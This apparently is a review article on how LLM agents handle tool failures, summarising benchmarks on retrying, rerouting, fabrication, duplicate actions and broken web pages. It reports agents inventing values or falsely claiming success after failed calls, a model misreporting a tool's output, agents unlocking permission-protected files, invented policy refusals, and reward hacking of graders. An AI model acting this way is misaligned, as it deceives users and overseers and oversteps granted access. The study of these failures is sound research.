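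(100% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 62.5%

The nine models averaged 59.8% on the same calculation. A program that never tries a second tool could match their overall score, though the comparison is rough because the models also had to carry out the rest of each task.

In the rerun in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, three small models without the added recovery layer passed 48.3% of single-route runs with a permanent fault but only 2.7% with a transient one. An agent that usually gives up at the first error would produce this pattern. Pooling the two figures would give such an agent a recovery rate of about 25%, even though nearly all of its passes came from giving up.

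The level-by-level results in *When Tools Fail* let readers distinguish stopping from rerouting. The table gives averages for explicit permanent faults across the six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Type of task | What recovery requires | Success without a fault | Recovery, standard prompt | Recovery, failure-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single route | Stopping | 72.6% | 10.7% | 29.1% |
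| Substitute tool | Switching to another tool | 59.4% | 55.3% | 60.6% |
| Two chains | Switching to the other chain | 58.7% | 25.0% | 26.6% |
| Several branches | Rerouting within a longer task | 40.6% | 21.9% | 24.5% |

(Recovery can exceed fault-free success because the recovery rate leaves out runs that never met the fault.)

The low figure for stopping under the standard prompt needs careful interpretation, because that prompt includes an instruction to complete all the sub-tasks but none to stop after a permanent failure. An agent that skips the broken step and continues with the others may be trying to follow those instructions, yet the run counts as a failure to recover.

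An average over the four levels can be a very misleading measure of persistence. Under the failure-aware prompt, GPT-5.5 stopped correctly in 85.71% of single-route runs with an explicit permanent fault, but recovered in only 5.15% of two-chain runs, down from 11.11% under the standard prompt. Its average across the levels was still about 44%, the third highest of the nine models, even though it seldom switched to the second chain.

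### Rerouting as evidence of a goal

Switching tools is stronger evidence of a persistent goal than retrying, because the agent has to find another tool that does the same job, give it the right inputs and fit its output into the remaining steps. The models often did this when a direct substitute was available. Under the failure-aware prompt, the seven models in the table completed 57.9% of the substitute-tool tasks with an explicit permanent fault, only slightly below the 59.4% they completed without any fault.

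Like the substitute-tool tasks, the two-chain tasks have two valid routes each on average, and the models did about equally well on both types when nothing broke. But under the standard prompt, the recovery rate from explicit permanent faults was 25.0% on the two-chain tasks, compared with 55.3% on the substitute-tool tasks. The models seem to be much better at replacing a single step than at switching from one sequence of tools to another. Some of the difference could also come from the scoring, if agents combined parts of the two chains in ways that the designers' list does not allow.

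Simple matching by similarity might explain much of the models' success with substitute tools. Some of the available tools have very similar names, such as get_account_balance and get_account_balance_bank_api, so a program that responded to an error by calling the tool with the most similar description could often find the right substitute. It would do worse when the alternative was a chain of tools that did not individually resemble the broken one, and the models also do worse in those cases. They still completed about a quarter of the two-chain tasks after a permanent fault, which is harder to explain by similar names. A direct test would run the matching program on the same tasks and count how often the models succeed where it fails.

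The wording of ToolMaze's requests also limits what rerouting can show. ToolMaze instructs the model that writes each request to mention every step in order, so the agent receives the task already divided into parts. When a tool breaks, the agent can look for another way to do that step without considering why the user wanted it. A request that stated only the final result would test the agent's pursuit of a goal more directly, because the agent would have to work out the steps itself and revise them after the failure.

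### The effect of the failure-aware prompt

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 6.75% of tasks with a silent transient fault under the standard prompt and 43.25% under the failure-aware prompt. The tasks, tools and false results were the same in both conditions, so Gemini could already detect many of the errors and retry, and the additional instructions led it to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 5.75% to 27.75% on the same faults, while MiniMax M2.7 stayed at about 9%.

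This makes it hard to treat the recovery rate as a measure of the agent's own disposition to persist. If it were one, a few sentences from the developer would have made Gemini more than six times as persistent. A lasting disposition should have some effect on behavior without a reminder, and it should not vary this much with the wording of the prompt.

There is a reasonable reply. The failure-aware prompt supplies information as well as instructions, because it warns the agent that tools may return bad data. Someone who wants an accurate temperature but trusts the thermometer completely will not check it until a friend mentions that it sometimes sticks. The warning changes what the person believes and leaves the goal as it was. Gemini's improvement could have the same explanation, with a constant goal and a new reason to doubt its tools. The scores fit this account as well as they fit the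 idea that Gemini was following an instruction to check. (Kraishan's added line asked for a check without warning that tools might fail, and had no clear effect. The models and the errors were different too, so the contrast proves little.)

Explicit permanent faults allow a better comparison because the error message already reports that the tool has failed. With these faults, the failure-aware prompt raised correct stopping on single-route tasks by 18.4 points. It raised recovery by only 5.3 points on substitute-tool tasks, 1.6 points on two-chain tasks and 2.6 points on multi-branch tasks, even though it also includes advice that other combinations of tools may work. Most of the gain therefore came from stopping, and the agents already switched tools about as often without the extra advice.

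Of the ToolMaze results, this one best supports the argument that recovery shows a persistent goal, because rerouting depends little on advice about failures. But both prompts tell the agent to complete every sub-task, which raises the same doubt as Kraishan's instruction to keep working toward the goal.

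## Missing files, denied access and invented answers

An agent told to complete every sub-task has a reason to make up a result it cannot get. Unlike ToolMaze, RetryRealistic, the test environment that Kaynar and colleagues built from real files and databases, counts runs with made-up results separately.

### Real files and a broken call

For each run, the software sets up a fresh folder with the task's files, databases and scripts. The agent has eight tools to read files, write files, list a folder, check whether a file exists, query a database, send web requests, do arithmetic and run commands from a list of 24. The minimum number of tool calls needed for each of the 30 tasks ranges from two to seven. Kaynar and colleagues ran each task three times for each type of fault that suited it, using Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. That gave 525 faulted runs per agent,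 or 2,100 in all. The results include 118 of these runs in which the agent never made the call that was due to fail.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified each final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Any wrong value that an agent asserted counted as fabricated. Honest failure is broader than its name suggests because it covers every other run without a correct answer. It includes runs where the agent repeats a failing call until its 20 steps run out and never answers, and runs where the agent finishes the job but reports only that its results are in a file.

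Kaynar and colleagues first considered sorting the runs by behaviour, with categories such as retry loops and drift from the original goal. Two judge models chose the same category for only 67% of a sample of 216 runs (kappa 0.58). They agreed on the three outcomes 94% of the time (kappa 0.91), so the study uses those instead. The discarded categories are more directly relevant to goals, but the judges disagreed about them even with the full record of each run.

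### Results by model and by fault

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered at similar rates, but when they did not recover, DeepSeek usually failed honestly, while Claude Haiku fabricated an answer slightly more than half the time. The Llama models' low scores are harder to interpret, because some of the tasks may have been too hard for the smaller models even with working tools. Each agent also did 90 runs without a tool fault, but Kaynar and colleagues do not report the results of those runs.

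| Fault | Can a retry clear it? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | No | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | No | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | No | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | No | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Not found | No | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Script error | No | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Timeout | Yes | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
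| Network error | Yes | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Database locked | Yes | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents did almost as well when a file or record was missing as when a call timed out, even though retrying alone would fix none of the "not found" faults. This is good evidence that agents found other ways to do the task, though these may often have been simple. The experimenters produce this fault by intercepting calls to one tool, so a missing file is still on the disk, and an agent may be able to open it with a shell command. When permission is denied, the operating system locks the file against every tool, which probably explains much of the gap between the two faults (58.6% and 6.6%).

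With partial data, the tool typically returns a plausible fragment, such as half the rows of a table. The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the effect, because the fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. It can't shorten a result that has only one row, for example.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault determines how agents fail more than the choice of model does. In their analysis, fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so neither accounts for much. The conclusion also relies heavily on one of the nine fault types, partial data. Across the other eight, fabrication rates range from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower range than the one between models.

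### Changing only what the tool returns

Partial data and denied permissions differ in several ways at once, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They took 27 tasks in which the failing call fetches data and varied only what that call returned, keeping the tool, the point of failure and its permanence the same.

| Content returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
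| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

When the tool reported that the data was unavailable, agents admitted failure about as often as when it returned misleading data. But they found the right answer 18.5 percentage points more often, and fabricated answers less often by about the same amount. Retrying could not clear the fault, so nearly all of those correct answers must have come by another route. This is the study's most favourable result for the argument from recovery, because the task stays the same and agents that can see the obstacle often find a way round it.

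The experiment also casts doubt on part of the paper's explanation that agents report failure because a hard denial leaves them no data to misuse. Agents that met a plain denial in the experiment answered correctly in 60.5% of runs. The 78.1% honest-failure rate for denied permissions must therefore come mainly from how hard it was to get past a locked file.

The effect varied by model. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after being denied access. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% and 33% of runs, respectively, so misleading data can explain little of its fabrication.

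### Retrying the same call

When the fault was permanent, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times were correct in 10.9% of 129 runs, failed honestly in 82.2% and fabricated in 7.0%. Agents that repeated it at most once were correct in 45.1% of 1,322 runs, failed honestly in 34.3% and fabricated in 20.7%. Visible persistence was therefore associated with failure. Kaynar and colleagues use the same figures to argue that agents do not usually fabricate after repeatedly retrying a broken tool. Most agents that fabricated had never retried.

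The test's design accounts for part of this pattern. An agent that finds another route after the first error has no reason to retry the old one, so a high retry count is partly a sign that the agent found no other route.

The type of fault also confounds the comparison. A tool that returns half the rows has not visibly failed, so nearly all runs with partial or malformed data fall in the low-retry group, whatever the agent does. The published percentages are consistent with 324 runs for each of these two faults and 177 fabrications across both. Without those runs, the fabrication rate in the low-retry group falls from 20.7% to about 14%. Of the runs with permission or login faults, 22% reached two or more retries, and these made up roughly half of all runs with that many retries. Agents rarely got past permission or login faults by any method, so these runs lower the success rate of the high-retry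 groups. Within these two faults, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

A retry count measures how long an agent sticks to one means. James's iron filings would score very highly on it.

### Allowing agents to unlock the file

RetryRealistic uses a kind of system where the owner of a locked file can unlock it with the chmod command, but the standard version of the test blocks such repairs. Kaynar and colleagues removed the block and reran the 24 tasks that involve denied permissions. DeepSeek's correct answers rose from 7 to 59 of 72 runs (9.7% to 81.9%), while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0 to 3 (4.2%).

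The task was the same before and after, so it is much more likely that DeepSeek had lacked the means than that its goal had changed. A low recovery rate can therefore come from the experimenters' rules about what an agent may do. Llama-3.1-8B had the same permission and hardly benefited, so ability matters too. (It may not have thought of the repair, or it may have failed at the rest of the task. The totals do not distinguish these.)

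DeepSeek's repairs are weaker evidence of a goal than the jump suggests. Changing a file's permissions is a standard response to this error message, and probably appears many times in the training data of any model trained on programmers' writing. A program that unlocked each locked file and tried again would get past the same error. This kind of persistence may also be undesirable. File permissions often exist to keep people out, and an agent that removes them may exceed what its user would allow, like a coding agent that works around a service's denial of access.

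### Two explanations of fabrication

An agent that makes up an answer may want only an answer that looks finished, or it may want the true answer and have mistaken false data for accurate data. If false data is the cause, agents should rarely make up answers when the tool clearly reports an error.

The second explanation fits the partial-data cases well. In 554 of the 609 runs where agents received partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for this pattern, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. This pattern is consistent with Kraishan's finding that agents notice far fewer silent faults than explicit ones.

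A monitor that Kaynar and colleagues added to catch false answers provides further support. It rejects any figure that appears in no tool output and any total that doesn't match a recalculation from the rows the agent retrieved. With these checks done in code, overall fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.4%, but on partial data it rose from 38.3% to 40.7%. The wrong totals passed because the agents had calculated them correctly from incomplete data.

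Agents fabricated answers in 16.0% of runs after a message that the data was unavailable, so false data cannot explain them. The figure may overstate how often agents invent values, because the fabricated class covers every wrong value an agent asserts, including arithmetic mistakes made after switching to another source. Scores from the fault-free runs would show how often the agents make such mistakes anyway, which matters most for Llama-3.1-8B.

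#### The honesty prompt and the removal of reasoning

Two further experiments keep the same faults but change the agent's instructions or its way of working. In one, Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling the agent to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission, and from 13% to 7% after a login error. It did not fall on partial data (38% before, 40% after). An agent that believes its data is complete has no reason to apply the clause, so this result again fits the false-data explanation.

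The drop on explicit errors is harder to explain this way. Those agents already had the error message, and the clause added no information about the tool, only an instruction for what to do without a result. At least some of them could apparently have reported the failure without the clause but asserted a value instead. Yet any aim behind those answers is not very persistent if a single clause can override it in half the cases.

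In the other experiment, the agents acted without writing out their reasoning first. The share of correct answers barely changed, at 45.5% against 45.6%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Almost all of the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. Fabrication rose in every model and for every type of fault, and on partial data it went from 38% to 52%.

Fabrication increased when the agents' reasoning was taken away. This counts against deliberate pretence, because if agents fabricated after reasoning that a finished-looking answer would do, removing the reasoning should have reduced fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives the agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. Since fabrication also rose on explicit faults, reasoning may help agents decide to admit a failure they have already noticed. The result is compatible with a trained habit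 of ending with an answer, which written reasoning sometimes interrupts.

#### When there is no true answer to find

In RetryRealistic, an agent can nearly always try another source. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* describes a test without this option. Each question asks for a value that only one tool can supply, such as an account balance, and every call to that tool fails in the same way. The experimenters count a response as dishonest if it asserts a value without support or gives a false reason for withholding one. Under a typical deployment prompt, the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no dishonest responses when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned the placeholder "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45.3% of responses were dishonest.

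Some of these responses repeat the placeholder as if it were the balance. Neither explanation fits that very well, since a placeholder is a poor imitation of a finished answer, and an agent that wanted the true balance should see that the placeholder isn't a balance. The model may have been trying only to pass on whatever the tool returned. The deployment prompt told it to base its answer on the tool's value, though the rate was still 30.2% without that instruction. By contrast, only 3.5% of answers were dishonest when the tool's output broke off before the requested value. Truncation did far more harm in RetryRealistic, where the remaining rows can still be added up into a total.

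Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87% overall when the model was required to write a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. An instruction to check the result, without writing such a line, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. So the model could recognise most of the unusable values once its answer had a place to record the failure. The instruction requiring the line also listed what counts as a failure, including redacted and unreadable values, so some of the improvement may come from that information.

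*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models fabricate results when they can see that a tool call failed. In each of 100 tasks, a model sees a request and a record of a failed tool call, such as a crashed test program, and writes a reply. Without special instructions, six models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies. For the three models tested first (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3), the rate was near zero when the request was neutral, was urgent or made plain that the user expected an answer, but 85.0% when the request forced a choice. The different kinds of request came with different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

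A standing preference for finished-looking answers should have shown up under neutral requests as well. Zhu and colleagues' results look more like compliance, with the models supplying the kind of answer the request demanded even without evidence for it. As a version of the first explanation, compliance fits explicit errors better than a general wish to look finished does. False data remains the better explanation for the wrong totals that agents calculated from partial tables.

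Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, reports another effect of wording. Four older models received empty or malformed results marked as successful, and in 56.6% of valid runs they treated these as real data. This figure includes replies such as "no transactions found", which is a natural reading of an empty list. When Singh added a line about protecting privacy and security to the system prompt, replies that blamed a non-existent policy or restriction rose from 1 of 396 to 15 of 380. The prompt's vocabulary is the most likely source of these made-up refusals, since they don't look like finished answers and nothing in the empty data suggests them.

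#### Where the habit could come from

Models' habit of giving answers that look finished could come from training. In its GPT-5 system card (2025), a report on the model's testing and safety, OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning can teach a model to trick a fallible grader, because a successful trick earns a high reward. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. In a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed 11% of the new model's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. For questions about missing images, the rates were 9% and 87%. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

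A model's final answer gives only indirect evidence of what produced it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a case in which a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Researchers traced the internal signals that led to this number and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output. They found no sign that an intention to deceive had produced the false report. However, signals associated with deception became active once the model had written the number, which the researchers interpret as the model recognising that its report was misleading.

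This case fits neither explanation of fabrication. The model had the correct answer and did not rely on the tool's false one, but it still misreported what the tool had returned. A grader who checked only the final number would have marked the response correct.

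## Failures that arrive after the action has taken effect

A tool can also complete an action correctly and fail only when it sends the confirmation. Suppose an agent has to transfer 100 dollars from an account that holds 500. It sends the request, the bank's server moves the money, and the network loses the reply. The agent sees only a timeout. If it repeats the call and gets a confirmation, 200 dollars have moved, and the account holds 300 instead of 400. The log shows a failed attempt followed by a success, which looks like a good recovery from a transient fault. A scorer that checks for a success message would miss the second transfer, which a comparison of end states like Kraishan's would detect.

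*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response, which the agent sees, from the effect, which is what happened on the server. After a timeout, the request may never have arrived, the server may have completed the action without the reply reaching the agent, or the request may still be on its way. The agent sees the same message in all three cases, so an agent trying to make exactly one transfer has to find out what happened some other way, usually by reading the account's list of transactions.

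### Idempotency and its limits

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a balance to $400 is idempotent, but subtracting $100 from it is not. A service can make a payment safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to the request. The service carries out the first request with that key and returns the stored result for any repeat, so an agent that retries with the same key cannot move the money twice.

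The key protects only against duplicates. If the request never arrived and the agent gives up, the money stays where it was. If the agent entered the wrong account number, the key only prevents the wrong transfer from happening twice. Until a reply gets through, the agent still doesn't know whether to tell the customer that the money is on its way.

Xu (2026) measured this last limit in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. Xu collected 96 responses from two language models to 24 constructed cases, then replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's calls. The actions added an alert to a list, created or updated a ticket, or changed a case's status. A record kept at the target counted every effect separately from the software's own log. Xu tested ten types of fault, including crashes before and after the action, lost or delayed replies, repeated requests, invalid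 authorisation and tampering with records, and ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

The original trials could not confirm that the lost-reply fault had occurred, so Xu tested it again in a supplement, with 100 trials planned for each of five versions on each platform:

| Version of the software | Trials with a duplicated action | Trials with an unknown outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three simpler versions (each) | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
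| Keys and a log of actions, but no check afterwards | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Keys, log and a check of the target after the fault | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Without the check, the software never duplicated an action, but it also never recovered, because it could not establish whether the action had taken place. With the check, it recovered in every trial. These are the Linux results. Windows showed the same pattern, with one trial missing.

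The duplicates came from all 32 alert trials and all 34 ticket trials. The 34 status changes produced none, because the target rejects a change from a status the case no longer has. Updating a ticket twice can leave it with the same content, so the end state may have been wrong only for the alerts.

No language model ran during these trials, so they cannot show what an agent would choose to do, but they do provide a null model. The full version is fixed code, yet it checks the target's state after a failure and acts on what it finds. Checking the state before acting is therefore not enough to show a goal, just as retrying is not enough, since a retry loop does that too.

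### Pursuing a success message or an end state

A lost reply distinguishes two hypotheses that predict the same behavior under most other faults. The first is that the agent follows the rule "repeat until the tool reports success". The second is that the agent is guided by the end state the user wants, so it checks the current state before acting again. Both predict one transfer if the request never arrived, but if only the reply is missing, the retry rule predicts two.

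| Response to the timeout | Request never arrived | Action done, reply lost | Request still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat until the tool reports success | 1 transfer | 2 transfers | 2 transfers |
| Never repeat | 0 transfers | 1 transfer | 1 transfer |
| Check, and repeat only if the transfer is missing | 1 transfer | 1 transfer | 2 transfers, if the check comes too early |
| Repeat with the same idempotency key | 1 transfer | 1 transfer | 1 transfer |

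A fair test needs both of the first two columns, because an agent that never repeats anything also avoids duplicates. It also needs a non-idempotent action. If the service supports idempotency keys, an agent that only repeats the call with its original key also reaches the right state, so the test can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

A duplicate does not prove that the agent was pursuing a success message. The agent may have wanted exactly one transfer and wrongly taken the timeout to mean that nothing had happened. It may also have been following instructions. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues told their baseline agent to retry failed calls without checking, so its duplicates reveal little about what it would have done without that instruction.

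### Checking the state of a real application

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a private installation of GitLab, a platform where software teams store files and track tasks as "issues". The agent has to read some files, look at the existing issues, create exactly one new issue, write a report file, verify the result and return a short final statement. The prompt supplies the text of the issue and the report, so the difficulty is in carrying out the steps. Afterwards, a program checks the files and issues in GitLab instead of relying on the agent's statement. For full success, the agent must also have done the reading and verification and returned a valid final statement.

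An earlier part of the study, which includes lost replies, tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 on six tasks, with two agent frameworks and two repetitions. The totals below combine the three models and leave out a few runs with unknown outcomes.

| Condition | Full success, plain agent | Full success, with safety controls |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 68 of 72 (94%) | 62 of 71 (87%) |
| Request never sent | 65 of 72 (90%) | 37 of 72 (51%) |
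| Reply lost after the action | 60 of 72 (83%) | 61 of 72 (85%) |
| Reply lost, then one out-of-date reading | 13 of 71 (18%) | 49 of 72 (68%) |

The plain agents did well both when they had to resend the request and when they had to avoid resending it. Blindly resending would have failed in the second case, so most of these runs fit the end-state hypothesis better. But the task instructions included inspecting existing issues and verifying the result, so the agents had a reason to check even if they would not have done so unprompted.

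In the last row, GitLab has already created the issue, but the agent's next reading shows the state from before it was created. An agent that checks will conclude that the issue is missing and create another. That probably explains much of the fall to 18%, though the scores do not count duplicates separately, and some runs may have failed for other reasons. An agent with the right goal would make the same mistake if it had this false information.

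The safety controls helped greatly with the out-of-date reading, but success fell from 90% to 51% when the request had never been sent. This is the cost of caution: software that holds an agent back from repeating an action will sometimes leave necessary work undone. (The controls differed from the plain setup in several ways, so duplicate prevention alone may not account for the change.)

Gupta's main comparison, with 1,944 planned runs, has no lost-reply condition. It uses nine tasks and the same three models to test whether advice helps after rate limits, server errors, a forged verification result or a permission revoked midway. GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 124 of 216 runs with advice listing the unfinished steps, compared with 142 of 216 with a neutral reminder to continue. In all 20 cases where only the neutral version succeeded, the agent had met a rate limit of one or five seconds.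 After the advice, it made no more tool calls and reported that the task was incomplete. This may be because the advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. The results for the other two models were inconclusive.

The same runs illustrate why Gupta scores the end state and the report separately. Of the 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 left GitLab in the correct state but failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final statement, and 311 had also skipped some required reading. A scorer that relied on the final statement would have missed work the agents had done.

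Later experiments tested lost replies again with revised controls. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every lost-reply run with a known outcome, with or without advice, but the software also restricted repeated writes, so this success cannot be attributed to the models alone. GPT-4o mini did better with advice even when the request had never been sent. On six new tasks, it reached the correct state in 20 of 24 such runs after advice, compared with 9 of 24 after a neutral message. The advice included both an explanation that a timeout does not show whether an action took effect and a suggested next step, so the improvement could have come from better information or from following directions.

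### When the agent chooses whether to check

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests the two hypotheses more cleanly. Nine models worked with six simulated services, including billing, email, social media and software deployment, while a hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. Some calls timed out without taking effect, and others timed out after taking effect. The error messages and all other conditions were identical.

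An agent that never checked the state could not do well both when the request had never arrived and when only the reply was missing. If it repeated the call with probability *p*, it would succeed with probability *p* in the first case and 1 − *p* in the second, so its two success rates would add up to 100%. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of lost-reply cases. When the request demonstrably had not taken effect, agents completed the task in 99% of cases. These results rule out blind repetition as these models' usual response to a timeout. In Li's logs, they also nearly always read the state first.

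Two weaker models duplicated actions in 18% of cases where the action succeeded but the reply was lost and the call timed out. When the models received a server error instead of a timeout, the weaker models' rate rose to 47% and the stronger models' rate rose to 8%, although the action had still succeeded. The desired end state was the same in both cases. A plausible explanation is that a server error looks more like proof of failure than a timeout does, so the models were less inclined to check whether the action had worked.

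Checking whether an action had taken effect worked badly when the original request was still pending. In those cases, the six strongest models duplicated the action 56% of the time. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on a simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It looked at the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. It then checked the posts once more and reported the task as complete. The first request took effect after that, so the announcement was posted twice.

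Li proves that reading the records cannot always prevent this. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time *T* when the original request never arrives. It must then send a second request before *T* has passed. Now suppose that the original takes effect after a delay *δ*, and that new entries appear in the records after a further lag *λ*. If

*δ* > *T* + *λ*

the records look the same in both situations until the agent has sent its second request. It therefore sends one in both, and in the second situation it creates a duplicate. If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long, allow for the lag and then read the records. Without such a limit, a duplicate of this kind says little about the agent's goal, because even an agent that cared only about the end state could make it.

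The agents' final reports did not reliably reveal these errors. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. Many of these agents could not have known about the duplicate, including those in a condition where the network delivered a successful request twice and no error appeared.

### Checking first as a trained routine

Checking the state before repeating a call is standard advice in software engineering, and a model could have learned it simply as a response to a timeout. Li's scripted agent follows a fixed rule to check first, and it gets much the same results as the strongest models. It avoids duplicates after lost replies but fails when a request is still on its way.

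Some of the models' behaviour is more flexible than that script. When a service offered no way to read back the result, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of cases where the action had taken effect. They attached idempotency keys without being told to in 98% of cases where the service accepted them. Reading a list, asking a person and attaching a key are different means to one end, the pattern James and Nagel looked for. But the environment contained cues for all of them. The tool descriptions mentioned the keys, the system prompt mentioned the operator, and the task required every action to happen exactly once.

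On faults that a check could resolve, removing that last request raised the duplicate rate from 4% to 7% in the stronger models tested and from 29% to 51% in the weaker ones. The stronger models mostly checked anyway, so the request explains little of their behaviour. Much of the weaker models' care seems to have depended on it.

An agent guided by the end state should also check more often when more is at stake. Li compared emails and comments, which the agents could not take back, with actions they could reverse. After an ambiguous fault, agents repeated the irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of cases and the reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that agents took extra care with irreversible actions.

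A better test would change which end state is desirable. With an emergency alert, for example, a duplicate might be harmless, a missing alert could lead to deaths, and checking whether the first one was sent might take ten minutes. An agent that always checks before retrying would still check, whereas one guided by the end state would resend the alert at once.

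## Changed pages and failing websites

A web-browsing agent may encounter a site that stops responding, or one that responds normally but whose controls have moved. Both problems lower the success rate, but they test different things.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular kettle from a particular shop. The agent has bought from this shop before and noted that it should click the orange "Checkout" button at the top right of the basket page. During an outage, the page doesn't load, and nobody can buy the kettle until the server comes back. The old instructions then work again, so a simple retry rule is enough to complete the purchase.

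The shop might instead redesign the page, so that the button is labelled "Continue" and sits below the order summary. The kettle is still one click away, but the click the agent remembers no longer works, and neither waiting nor repeating it will help. The agent has to find a different action that leads to the same purchase, which Nagel calls plasticity. A redesign therefore tests plasticity more directly than an outage does.

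This reasoning assumes that the agent remembers a route that the change could disrupt. Most benchmarks start each run with an empty memory, so any route the agent remembers comes from its training. If the training data included many shops with a "Continue" button under the order summary, the agent may find the new page easier than the old one.

### Reasons for a missing order

After the redesign, an agent may fail to place an order because it doesn't recognize "Continue" as the checkout button, and so reports that the basket has no checkout. Another may recognize the button but click a few pixels to one side of it. A third may save the kettle to a wish list instead and declare the task done. All three runs leave the shop's records without an order, but only the third is evidence against a persistent goal.

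Whether an agent has changed its goal depends on what the user wanted. An agent that buys the same kettle from another shop has found another way to reach the goal if the user just needs a kettle, but it has changed the goal if the user has a gift card for the first shop.

Researchers usually classify such failures afterwards, from what the agent wrote. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts a missed click as an operating error only if the agent's reasoning names the correct target. But agents don't always write down what they noticed, so it would be better to repair one thing at a time and see how many of the failed orders then succeed. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) provides much of what this needs, with a single switch that replaces one control on a page with a different version while keeping the prompt and success conditions the same.

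Suppose that an agent places 80 orders in 100 runs on the old page and 50 on the new one. Describing the new button's position in the prompt helps the agent perceive the button and raises the total to 65. Software that also makes every click on the button register helps the agent operate it and raises the total to 75. The five orders still missing are a rough upper limit on how many were lost because the agent's aim changed, since some may be due to chance. The description should state where the button is without telling the agent to press it, because an instruction could also redirect an agent that had stopped trying to place the order.

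### Pages that fail to load

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) places a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the site. The proxy alters some of the site's responses, so neither the agent nor the benchmark needs any changes. To simulate a network error, it adds a ten-second delay and shows an error page. To simulate a server error, it returns the error code 500. It can also delay the page's JavaScript, which leaves some buttons missing or unresponsive for a while.

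The main tests used three agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. SteP attempted 660 tasks on the WebArena benchmark's simulated sites, REAL's demonstration agent attempted 112 tasks on copies of popular sites, and WebVoyager's agent attempted 643 tasks on live sites. Kara and colleagues also repeated the runs with an added prompt instruction to refresh the page after a transient error.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, refresh advice | Server error | Server error, refresh advice |
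|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

Network errors reduced task completion the most on all three benchmarks, although on REAL the drop was only from 19 completed tasks to five. The effect of delayed JavaScript depended partly on the software that controlled the browser. Agents using one program did worse with delays above five seconds, while WebVoyager's agent, which used another, did worse only with delays above 30 seconds.

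On WebArena, network errors cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, so SteP usually stopped early. That would have been reasonable if the site had been down for good. But on WebVoyager, advice to refresh the page brought success almost back to its normal level, so reloading must have cleared most of the errors. (For server errors on WebVoyager, the paper's text gives a gain of only 0.25%, which doesn't match its table.) To recover, the agents only had to reload the page and carry on as before, without finding another way to do the task.

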